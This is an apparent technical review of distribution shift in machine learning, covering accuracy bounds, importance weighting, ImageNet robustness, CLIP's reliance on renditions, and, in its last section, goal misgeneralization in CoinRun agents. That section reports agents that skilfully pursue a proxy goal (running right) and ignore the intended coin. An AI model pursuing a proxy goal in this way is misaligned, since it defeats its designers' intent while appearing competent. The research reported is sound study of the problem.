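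Let d_P(h, c) be the share of inputs from P on which the model h and the critic c give different labels, and d_Q(h, c) the same share for Q. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, c) = d_Q(h, c) − d_P(h, c)

If the critic's labels were the correct answers, Δ would be exactly the rise in the model's error from P to Q. The real rise is Δ(h, y\*), where y\* stands for the correct answers, and nobody can compute it without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, so Δ(h, y\*) ≤ Δ(h, c). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

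error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + Δ(h, c) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q))

The first two terms on the right are estimated from held-out samples of n_P and n_Q inputs, and the square-root term allows for sampling error. Suppose a model has a 9% error rate on 1,000 examples from P, and the critic differs from it on 2% of those and on 30% of 1,000 inputs from Q. With δ = 0.01, the upper limit is 9 + 28 + 10.7 = 47.7%. With 10,000 inputs from each side, the square-root term shrinks to 3.4 points. Some of the benchmark shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg used had as few as 68 test images, which makes the square-root term more than 18 points.

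An unrestricted critic would make the limit too high to be useful. For the garden camera, it could disagree with the model on every night picture and no others, which gives a Δ of 50 points and a limit of 59% before the sampling term, although the true error is 25.5%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear functions of the model's internal features or of its logits (its raw scores for each class). This restriction lowers the limit but makes the assumption more likely to fail.

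Rosenfeld and Garg argue for the assumption on the grounds that nobody chose the true labels to make this particular model fail, whereas the critic's labels come from a search for failure. This is plausible, but apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, as they acknowledge, so the evidence for it must come from testing the method on shifts where the labels are known. The assumption also fails for deployment B above. A critic that agrees with the model on P will also agree with it on Q, because the inputs are identical, so Δ is zero while the true error rises by 100 points.

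### Discounting disagreement in the overlap

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu point out a problem with DIS2 when P and Q overlap. The critic's training loss rewards agreement on P and disagreement on Q, so the two rewards conflict on an input that is equally common in both. Disagreeing on that input doesn't change Δ, because it adds as much to d_P as to d_Q. In practice, the critic disagrees with the model more than it needs to. Mishra and Liu simulated 4,000 small datasets with different amounts of overlap and found that, as the overlap grew, the DIS2 critics began to disagree with the model even on P, and the limits became looser than necessary.

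Their method, Overlap-aware Disagreement Discrepancy (ODD), trains a domain classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an input x came from Q, and multiplies the critic's disagreement loss on each input from Q by π(x). For the garden camera, π(x) is 1 for night pictures and much lower for those taken in daylight or at dusk, so training pushes the critic much less to disagree with the model on familiar pictures. The bound has the same form as before, except that Δ counts only disagreement outside the overlap region.

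Leaving out the overlap region requires a second assumption, that the model's mistakes on shared inputs contribute no more to its error under Q than under P. The garden camera satisfies this assumption, because daylight and dusk pictures contribute 5.5 points of error under Q and 9 under P. But if Q were 30% daylight and 70% dusk, these pictures would contribute 12 points, and the assumption would fail even though every picture was of a familiar kind and no answer had changed. A survey that reaches too few older people can produce this kind of shift.

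### How often the limits hold

Mishra and Liu compared the two methods on ten image datasets from the DIS2 experiments. The shifts included corrupted images and new subtypes of familiar objects. Some models were trained in the ordinary way, and others with methods that also use unlabelled images from Q. The table separates the domain-adversarial models, which include DANN, from the rest. All critics used the logits, and δ was 0.01.

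| Method | Average error, other models | Valid, other models | Average error, domain-adversarial models | Valid, domain-adversarial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIS2 | 15.3 points | 98.9% | 8.8 points | 75.0% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93.4% | 7.4 points | 73.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 28.6% | 8.3 points | 20.0% |

The average error is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, and a prediction is valid if the actual accuracy is at least as high as predicted. Average thresholded confidence is an older method that estimates accuracy instead of setting a lower limit on it. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of examples from P above it equals the model's accuracy on P, then reports the share of inputs from Q above that threshold. Its estimates were too high in more than 70% of cases, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too high about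 half the time.

ODD's predictions were over three points closer than DIS2's, but its limit failed in 6.6% of the non-adversarial cases, more than the 1% that δ = 0.01 allows. When the limit failed, accuracy was only 2.9 points below it on average. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates the overlap, as happens when the domain classifier is weak. This would make the critic agree with the model too often.

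They also tested a model that labels online comments as toxic or not. The training set left out comments tagged as referring to Black people, and the deployment set contained only those comments. Accuracy fell from about 75% to 65%. DIS2 gave a lower limit on deployment accuracy of about 58% and ODD gave one of about 63%, so both limits were correct and ODD's was much closer.

Both methods are less reliable on domain-adversarial features, as Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted for DIS2. A critic that matches the model on P and differs from it on Q can serve as a domain classifier with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. DANN trains the features so that domain classifiers fail. If no domain classifier can exceed 55% accuracy, no critic can have a Δ above 10 points, even if the model's error has risen by 40 points.

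*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness in how both methods train the critic. Gradient-based training cannot maximise a count of disagreements directly, so it minimises a smooth loss instead. With more than two classes, the critic that minimises this loss may not be the one with the largest Δ, even with unlimited data. Contradicting the model raises Δ on any input that is more common under Q than under P. But with ten classes, the DIS2 loss is still lower when the critic agrees with the model if p(x) is more than about 56% of q(x). The measured Δ is then too small, so the limit may be too low.

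Marchant and colleagues designed a loss without this flaw. It gave a larger discrepancy than the DIS2 loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For small values of δ, though, the limits from both losses still failed more often than they should have. ODD's discount also pushes the critic towards agreement, so ODD's limits may be tighter partly because the critic misses disagreement that a better search would find.

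### Importance weighting and the effective sample size

Importance weighting needs no critic, but a few large weights can make its estimate very unreliable. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i is the weight of example i. It equals the number of examples if all the weights are equal, and it approaches 1 if a single example has nearly all the weight.

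Suppose the garden camera's owner took a few pictures at night before the switch to all-night use, and has 1,000 labelled pictures from that period. As before, half of the deployment pictures are night pictures, and the model's error on those is still 40%.

| Night pictures among the 1,000 | Weight of each | Overlap | Effective sample size | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.60 | 354 | 2.5 points |
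| 10 | 50 | 0.51 | 40 | 7.8 points |
| 1 | 500 | 0.501 | 4 | 24.5 points |

In the last row, the estimated error is about 5.5% if the model classified the one night picture correctly and about 55.5% if it did not. Both estimates are far from the true error of 25.5%. The last two rows have almost the same overlap, but the effective sample size is ten times smaller in the last row, so an analyst needs to check the weights as well as the overlap.

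A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. If none of the 1,000 pictures were taken at night, the effective sample size is 857, but the estimate is the misleading 11% calculated earlier.

One way to avoid extreme weights is to compute them from fewer features. In Mandoline (2021), Mayee Chen, Goel and colleagues had users define slices, groups of inputs they expect to become more or less common. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that weights based on slices avoid the need to estimate a ratio over all features. The result depends on the user's choice of slices. If the camera's owner defines a single slice for low light, it covers 40% of the pictures from P and 80% of those from Q, so each low-light picture gets a modest weight of 2. But if all the low-light pictures from P were taken at dusk, the estimated error is 13%,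 because night pictures are treated as additional dusk pictures. Białek and colleagues left Mandoline out of their comparison because it needs users to define the slices.

### Recalibrating the model's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability with each prediction. If those probabilities are calibrated, their average gives the expected accuracy without labels. But probabilities calibrated on P are often wrong on Q. Suppose the camera's model gives every prediction 91% confidence, which is its accuracy under P. If the mix of pictures changes to 40% daylight and 60% dusk, its accuracy falls to 89%, but its confidence stays at 91%.

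Białek and colleagues designed Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) to correct this. It uses a domain classifier to compute importance weights, fits a new mapping from the model's scores to probabilities on the weighted examples from P, and applies that mapping to the scores on Q. In the camera example, the new mapping would convert a score of 91% to a probability of 89%. For accuracy and other metrics that average over individual examples, the estimate's error is at most the calibration error that remains under Q. PAPE uses the weights only to fit the mapping and then averages probabilities instead of right-or-wrong outcomes, which tends to reduce some of the noise in ordinary weighting.

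Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with 959 combinations of dataset and model. They trained the models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016 and estimated performance in batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. To compare datasets, they divided each estimate's error by the amount that accuracy varies by chance between batches of that size. By this measure, the average error was 0.97 for PAPE, 1.04 for importance weighting and 1.62 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. Chance variation alone would give about 0.8, so PAPE's advantage over weighting was small on average. It was much clearer in batches where performance had changed a lot.

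PAPE does not work under concept shift or for inputs outside P's support. Its weights also become harder to estimate as the number of features grows, so it suits tabular data, such as census answers, better than photographs.

### Letting some of the answers change

Chen and colleagues replace the covariate shift assumption with sparse joint shift, which permits some concept shift. The labels and a few features may change together in any way, but the other features must keep the same distribution for each combination of label and shifted features. In one example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Over two years the share who leave rises in some states and falls in others, but within each state, the customers who leave still look like those who left before.

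One study simulated a shift using COVID-19 test records. In the training data, 40% of younger people and 40% of older people tested positive. In the deployment data, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did, so the same age and symptoms now implied a different chance of infection.

We can detect this change from symptoms, without new test results. Suppose 70% of infected older people and 20% of uninfected ones have a cough. At a 40% infection rate, 40% of older people have a cough. If the share with a cough rises to 60%, the new infection rate r must satisfy 0.7r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.6, which gives r = 80%.

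The calculation would be impossible if coughs were equally common in infected and uninfected people. Chen and colleagues therefore require the unshifted features to have distributions that differ enough between labels, a condition they state as linear independence. This means that no more than half of the features can shift. Deployment B breaks that limit because its only feature is part of the shift. The assumption therefore excludes this counterexample but does not make it detectable.

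SEES searches for weights that depend on the label and a few features and that make the inputs from P match those from Q. In the COVID-19 simulation, accuracy fell by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a drop of 16.7 points, a method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3, and importance weighting estimated only 1.6. The simulation was designed to satisfy the assumption behind SEES, which favours SEES. On real shifts between states in employment data, its estimates were typically off by about 3 points, compared with 5.2 for the other two methods.

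Other researchers have had less success with SEES. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports tests with linear models in which only a few inputs shifted. That method scored 0.848 for detection power, and the others, including SEES, scored about 0.14.

The sparse joint shift assumption can also fail in ways that the unlabelled data do not reveal. This could happen if cough is the only recorded symptom and a new variant of the virus causes it in only 50% of infected older people. With an 80% infection rate, 44% of all older people would have a cough, and the equation above would give an estimated infection rate of 48%. Testing 100 randomly chosen older people would expose the error, because it measures the infection rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

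## Image models trained on photographs and tested on drawings

One model's accuracy before and after a shift doesn't show whether another model would have performed better. Researchers in image classification can compare models because they have hundreds trained on the same photographs and several test sets that share their categories. Some test sets contain new photographs and others contain drawings, so their overlap with the training data varies widely.

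### ImageNet and its variants

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for testing. Three later test sets use all or some of its categories:

- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 sketches.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 categories, such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons.

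Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a new test set, by following ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they report that the models they tested lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, and they conclude that the new images were slightly harder than the old ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed. A model that beat another by one point on the old test set usually beat it by more than one point on the new one.

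### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues studied this regularity with more than 3,000 models and a range of shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy after the shift against its in-distribution score. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit).

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, even old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it, even with as little as 1% of the data.

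The relationship is closest to linear when both axes use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple theoretical model. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the inputs of each are normally distributed around its own centre, μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

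acc_P = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit scale undoes Φ and leaves the fraction inside. Now let the shift shrink the centres by a factor α, push them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the standard deviation by γ. On the probit scale, the new accuracy is

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is linear, with the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the weights align with Δ. Two unrelated directions in a space with d dimensions are nearly at right angles when d is large, so this term is about 1/√d as large as β/γσ and is close to zero for images. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 84.1% falls to 75.8%, and one of 97.7% falls to 91.9%.

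The argument requires the weights to be independent of Δ. A model trained on other data may have learned something about the direction of the shift, and could then lie above the line.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's height above the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

effective robustness = acc_Q − β(acc_P)

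where β(acc_P) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with that in-distribution score. (This β is a function, unrelated to the distance β above.) Researchers fit the line to ordinary models trained only on P, which makes it a third baseline alongside the model's own in-distribution score and the reference model.

Taori and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why it is needed. The predictions in this table use an invented line that subtracts 0.4 on the probit scale.

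| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution score | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy after the shift | 75% | 76% |
| Fall | 5 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy predicted by the line | 67.1% | 81.1% |
| Effective robustness | +7.9 points | −5.1 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate after the shift, but a typical model that scores 90% before it would have done better. Comparing only the falls in accuracy would also be misleading. On this line, the fall shrinks from 12.9 points for a typical 80% model to 8.9 points for a typical 90% model, so the more accurate model would wrongly appear more robust.

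EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) is a large network also trained on 300 million images from outside ImageNet. For a network with its ImageNet accuracy, the line predicts a fall of 8.6 points on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2. Its accuracy fell by 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points, about an eighth of the predicted fall.

Taori and colleagues compared 204 models, including 86 designed or trained to be robust. On ImageNet-V2, few of them were noticeably above the line. The main exceptions were trained on much more data, although one network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line. Resistance to artificial damage such as blur and noise correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNet-V2 (0.24).

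Results varied more on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions. Models trained with extra data gained up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, and some models gained without extra data. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images, gave a gain of 11.2 points. Such distortions may widen the support of the training data even though they add no drawings.

A model can also have high effective robustness but low accuracy. One test used short runs of nearly identical video frames and counted a model as right only if it classified the hardest frame correctly. Networks trained on images altered to fool them averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the same network without this training, because the training had lowered their accuracy on ordinary frames too.

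### Shifts that break the line

ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because one network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than chance on these photographs. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy therefore bends sharply at ResNet-50, and a single line fitted to all the models would give misleading effective robustness scores.

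In the tumour-detection dataset from *WILDS*, accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new hospital do not follow a precise line. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so an evaluator at a new hospital can't use the in-distribution score to choose between such models.

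Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. This may be because the theoretical model assumes that the shift scales the variation in the data equally in every direction, and noise that is independent from pixel to pixel does not do this. When the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

Pre-trained models are a less consistent exception. They are trained on a large general dataset, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task at hand. Models pre-trained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite photographs but followed a different line for wildlife photographs taken by cameras in new places. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps models handle new camera angles but is of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

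### Why pre-training might help only outside the support

To look for a general rule, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted lines to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared 55 pre-trained models with those lines. Some of the pre-trained models were far above the line on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, the highest effective robustness (height above the line) was 1.80 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and learned from two billion captioned images.

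Their explanation starts from logistic regression, a linear model with weights w that predicts one of two labels, y = 1 or y = −1, from the sign of w·x. Training minimises

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. That direction is

Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace W, every step lies in W too. The part of the starting weights at right angles to W never changes, and the final weights are

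ŵ = w\*_P + (the part of w_start at right angles to W)

Here w\*_P lies in W and depends only on the training data. The second part contributes nothing to ŵ·x when x is in W, so the starting weights can affect the prediction only for inputs outside W, where they can determine it.

Suppose the garden camera's model uses two measurements, the shape of an animal's ears (a) and the amount of flash reflected by its eyes (b). It predicts "cat" if w_a·a + w_b·b is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The flash works only at night, and no training picture was taken then, so b is always 0 in training and w_b never changes. Suppose also that training always ends with w_a = 2. A model with an initial w_b of −1 and a pre-trained model with an initial w_b of 1.5 will make the same prediction for every picture taken by day or at dusk. At night, a cat with a = 0.2 and b = 1 gets a score of −0.6 from the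 first model, which classifies it as a dog, and 1.9 from the second, which classifies it correctly.

The pre-trained model benefits here because its starting weight happens to suit the new pictures. A bad starting weight would also remain after training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, a category in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

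The theorem applies to a linear model whose loss has a minimum that training reaches. A neural network can fit the same training data in many ways that differ even on familiar inputs, so for image models the theorem's conclusion is a hypothesis that needs testing.

### Tinted and inverted photographs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create two in-support and two out-of-support shifts. As a baseline, they trained one type of network from scratch, then compared it with models fine-tuned from two different pre-trained versions of the same network.

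| Shift | Training images | Deployment images | Effective robustness of pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint (in-support) | Half have a tint specific to their category, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
| Category frequency (in-support) | 500 of the categories are rare | The other 500 are rare | Close to zero |
| New tint (out-of-support) | No tint | All have a random tint | Substantial |
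| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The two tint experiments allow the most direct comparison because they use the same kind of deployment images. Pre-training helped when tints were new to the model, but not when the model had learned from its training images to associate a tint with a category.

The boundary between the two kinds of shift is gradual. Pre-training began to help when the researchers gave 90% of the training images a category-specific tint and the other 10% a random one. They suggest that pre-trained models learn more from a few randomly tinted examples. Very light fine-tuning also preserved some effective robustness on the misleading tint, but it lowered accuracy on both distributions. This fits the theorem, since light fine-tuning stops before the training data have fully determined the weights.

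### Dividing the drawings by support

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then divided three real test sets using a domain classifier and the cut-off of 0.2 described earlier.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

Pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support sketches and renditions than on the in-support ones. The out-of-support images were also harder, which left more room for improvement, so the researchers reweighted them to match the in-support images in difficulty, measured by how many of the baseline models got each image wrong. The difference shrank but remained large. The in-support result for sketches is less certain because it relies on only 162 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

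The ImageNet-V2 result is harder to fit to the rule. Four fifths of its images count as out-of-support, yet pre-training hardly helped on them. If the classifier's probabilities are right, ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 have an overlap of at most 0.35, which is surprisingly low for a test set designed to replicate the original. (The out-of-support images can contribute at most 0.2 × 0.81 and the others at most 0.19.)

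The two ImageNet-V2 groups are difficult to tell apart by eye, so the classifier may have relied on traces of image processing, as probably happened with the web collections that Liu and He compared. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the images are similar enough to ImageNet that extrapolation is not the main problem, and that models fail on them because more of them are hard. In either case, pre-training may not help even when a domain classifier labels images as out-of-support.

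If pre-training corrects poor extrapolation but not bias in the fine-tuning data, developers need to address the bias separately. The researchers tested this idea on a dataset of faces where 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A model that learns to predict hair colour from these pictures can use gender as a shortcut and do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on the whole dataset barely improved its effective robustness.

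The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on only 64 pictures: 32 originals and a copy of each with the hair colour digitally changed. This made the model accurate and robust, even though all the pictures were of women. Models trained from scratch on pictures of this kind needed many more to reach similar accuracy, and they generalised less well from women to men.

### Training CLIP without drawings

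The pre-trained models may have succeeded on sketches because they learned from photographs how to recognise objects in any style, or because their pre-training data already contained sketches. In the second case, an image outside the support of ImageNet could still be inside the support of the model's full training data. The results on upside-down photographs are some evidence of extrapolation, since such photographs are presumably rare on the web. Success on sketches is weaker evidence because sketches are common there.

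*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested the second explanation on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. CLIP can classify an image without fine-tuning by finding the category description that best matches it. Its high accuracy on drawings had led many researchers to assume that it generalises well to unfamiliar kinds of image.

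The researchers used a version of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, that had about 200 million images left after duplicates were removed. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images, which include photographs and high-quality computer renders, preserve fine texture. Renditions have flat or simplified textures and include most sketches and cartoons. The ambiguous group includes collages and images that are mainly text.

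They then trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and chose one to find natural images and another to find renditions. The one for renditions used Cohen-Wang and colleagues' density-ratio method. They raised each classifier's confidence threshold until its precision reached 98%, meaning that 98% of the validation images it selected had the right label.

A strict threshold also rejects many images of the right type. The natural-image classifier accepted only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, and the rendition classifier accepted 35% of the renditions. The original collection was large enough to still leave 57 million images for LAION-Natural and 16 million for LAION-Rendition. The researchers filtered the test sets the same way because ImageNet-R, for example, includes some natural images.

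They trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on three other sets of the same size. Renditions replaced 13 million of the natural images in one of these sets and 16 million in another. The third was a random sample of the 200 million images. This table gives average accuracy on the filtered test sets, which include the ImageNet variants and parts of DomainNet, a collection of images from about 345 categories in several styles.

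| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest natural | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them was less than half as high, and its effective robustness on them fell close to that of ordinary ImageNet models. Its accuracy on natural images was slightly better, so the drop can't come from a general loss of quality. It also can't come from having fewer images, because all four training sets were the same size.

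CLIP still learned something from photographs that helps with drawings. It scored 17.8%, whereas guessing would score well under 1% because most of the test sets have hundreds of categories.

### Near-duplicates and whole domains

An earlier experiment seemed to rule out this explanation. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and others from the same group removed training images that closely resembled test images. CLIP still did well, so it had not depended on copies of the test images.

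That pruning removed about 12 million of the collection's 200 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new domain classifiers to the remaining images and found at least 11 million renditions. A sketch of a dog in an unusual pose would have survived the pruning if no test image closely matched it, and it could still teach the model how sketches represent fur or ears.

Removing near-duplicates shows whether a model depends on having seen almost the same image, whereas removing renditions shows whether it depends on having seen the same style. Someone who checks a benchmark only for duplicates may find no contamination even if the model has seen the style of every test image in training.

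### How many drawings are enough

With training sets of 57 million images, accuracy on renditions rises from 17.8% with no renditions in the set to 40.8% with 13 million and 42.1% with 16 million. The first 13 million renditions add an average of 1.8 percentage points per million, and the next 3 million add an average of 0.4.

The random sample suggests that most of the gain comes with even fewer renditions. The researchers estimate that 8% to 14% of its images, or 4.5 to 7.9 million, are renditions, yet a model trained on it performs nearly as well as one trained on the set with 13 million. However, the sample also contains many ambiguous images, some of which probably help with drawings.

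Mayilvahanan and colleagues also looked for the best ratio of renditions to natural images at several smaller training-set sizes. Their main text gives a best ratio between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 1:1 to 3:1. An equal mixture falls within both ranges. The best range was about the same at each size.

The ratio also depends on how much each domain matters. The researchers weighted natural images and renditions equally, but a service whose users upload 95 photographs for every 5 drawings would want to give more weight to accuracy on photographs. The small losses on natural images in the table suggest that adding drawings would reduce that accuracy only slightly.

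In another experiment, they kept the natural images fixed and added renditions, so the total grew. Models that began with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Natural images therefore seem to teach features that become useful for drawings once the model has seen some drawings. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images. (The next section describes a mixing experiment with a game-playing agent.)

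### Filter errors, texture and scale

The filter was imperfect, and if 2% of LAION-Natural is mislabelled, it contains about 1.1 million images that are not clearly natural, some of them renditions. The main result therefore probably understates the effect, since any drawings left in the training set would have raised the 17.8%. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the images used to test the classifiers, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time. The classifiers' precision hardly changed with the new labels.

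Other errors could exaggerate the result. The researchers did not control which objects appear in each set, so LAION-Natural might have few pictures of things that people often draw. Its accuracy on natural test images makes a severe shortage unlikely, but average accuracy could be high even if particular categories had few images. The filter also removed ambiguous images, such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane, which might help a model connect the two styles. The mixed sets partly address this concern, because they also excluded ambiguous images and still restored the accuracy on renditions.

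The definition of "natural" limits the conclusion more. Image networks tend to rely heavily on texture, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues used texture to separate the two groups, so they removed the images most likely to teach a network to manage without texture. Dividing the data by viewpoint or setting instead might produce a smaller drop in performance. They expect the same pattern in other domains but tested only this one.

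It remains uncertain whether the result holds at larger scale. All the CLIP models in the experiment used a fairly small network, ViT-B/32, and at most 57 million training images, whereas the largest pre-trained model in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison was trained on two billion. The experiment was repeated with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate on most rendition test sets as its counterpart trained on a random sample. The researchers who ran the experiment argue that the pattern should continue at larger sizes. The steady ratio over a fourteenfold range makes this plausible, but two billion images is another 35 times larger, and a model trained on that many might learn more about shape from photographs alone.

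## A game-playing agent whose goal was always in the same place

A game-playing agent can get through an unfamiliar level skilfully and still end up in the wrong place. This differs from the failure of an image model that mistakes a drawing of a dog for a cat, which is a failure of recognition.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from numerical rewards instead of from correct answers. It takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation, to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. The agent's return is its total reward over one attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

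### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing agents on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward is a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like.

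In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then tested them on levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agents avoided the obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The researchers saw the same behaviour in ten separate training runs.

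During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one was intended. The researchers call the result goal misgeneralization. "Goal" here means the reward that an agent appears to be maximising, and doesn't imply that the agent has intentions. The goal the designers intended is the true goal, and the one that happened to coincide with it in training is a proxy goal.

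The relation between the coin and the reward never changed, so this is a covariate shift. It is also almost entirely out-of-support, because a coin in the middle of a level could not have come from the training distribution, P.

### When 2% of the coins move

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. They published the failure rates only as a plotted curve, which runs from 0% to 20%. One reader estimated from the first version of the plot that the failure rate at 2% was about a third of the rate at 0%.

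The overlap between P and the deployment distribution, Q, is only about 0.02 in this case, and a perfect domain classifier could still tell them apart with 99% accuracy. As with drawings in CLIP's training data, a small number of examples from the new distribution brought much of the benefit, even though the overlap is almost the same at 0% and 2%.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even the agents trained with no randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin seems to have had some influence on where they went.

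A small advantage over a baseline can also have other causes. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a normally trained agent did 3.63% better than a baseline and suggests that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Developers can also vary the coin's position slightly in every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Most of the coin positions in the test still never appeared in training, but the coin was no longer always at the end of the level during training.

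Varying the goal's position during training worked less well in a maze game, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained some agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner and others with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

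### Telling lost skill from a wrong goal

Suppose two agents collect nearly every coin in training and each then meets a different shift. For agent A, somebody changes the contrast of the screen, which Langosco and colleagues give as an example of a capability failure in their slides. For agent B, the coin moves. In this invented example, both agents play 100 levels after the shift:

| Outcome | Agent A, contrast changed | Agent B, coin moved |
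|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 40 | 40 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 60 | 5 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 0 | 55 |

The two agents have the same score, and DISDE would put both drops in its unfamiliar-input term. But agent A needs training with different screen settings, whereas agent B already plays well and needs training on levels that reward it for going somewhere else. More training on the original levels would not fix B's problem. Langosco and colleagues argue that B's kind of failure may also be more dangerous, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

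Langosco and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure on different levels. They measured capability failures (dying or getting stuck) on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization (reaching the end without getting the coin) on levels with randomly placed coins. Adding the two rates therefore does not give the overall failure rate after the shift.

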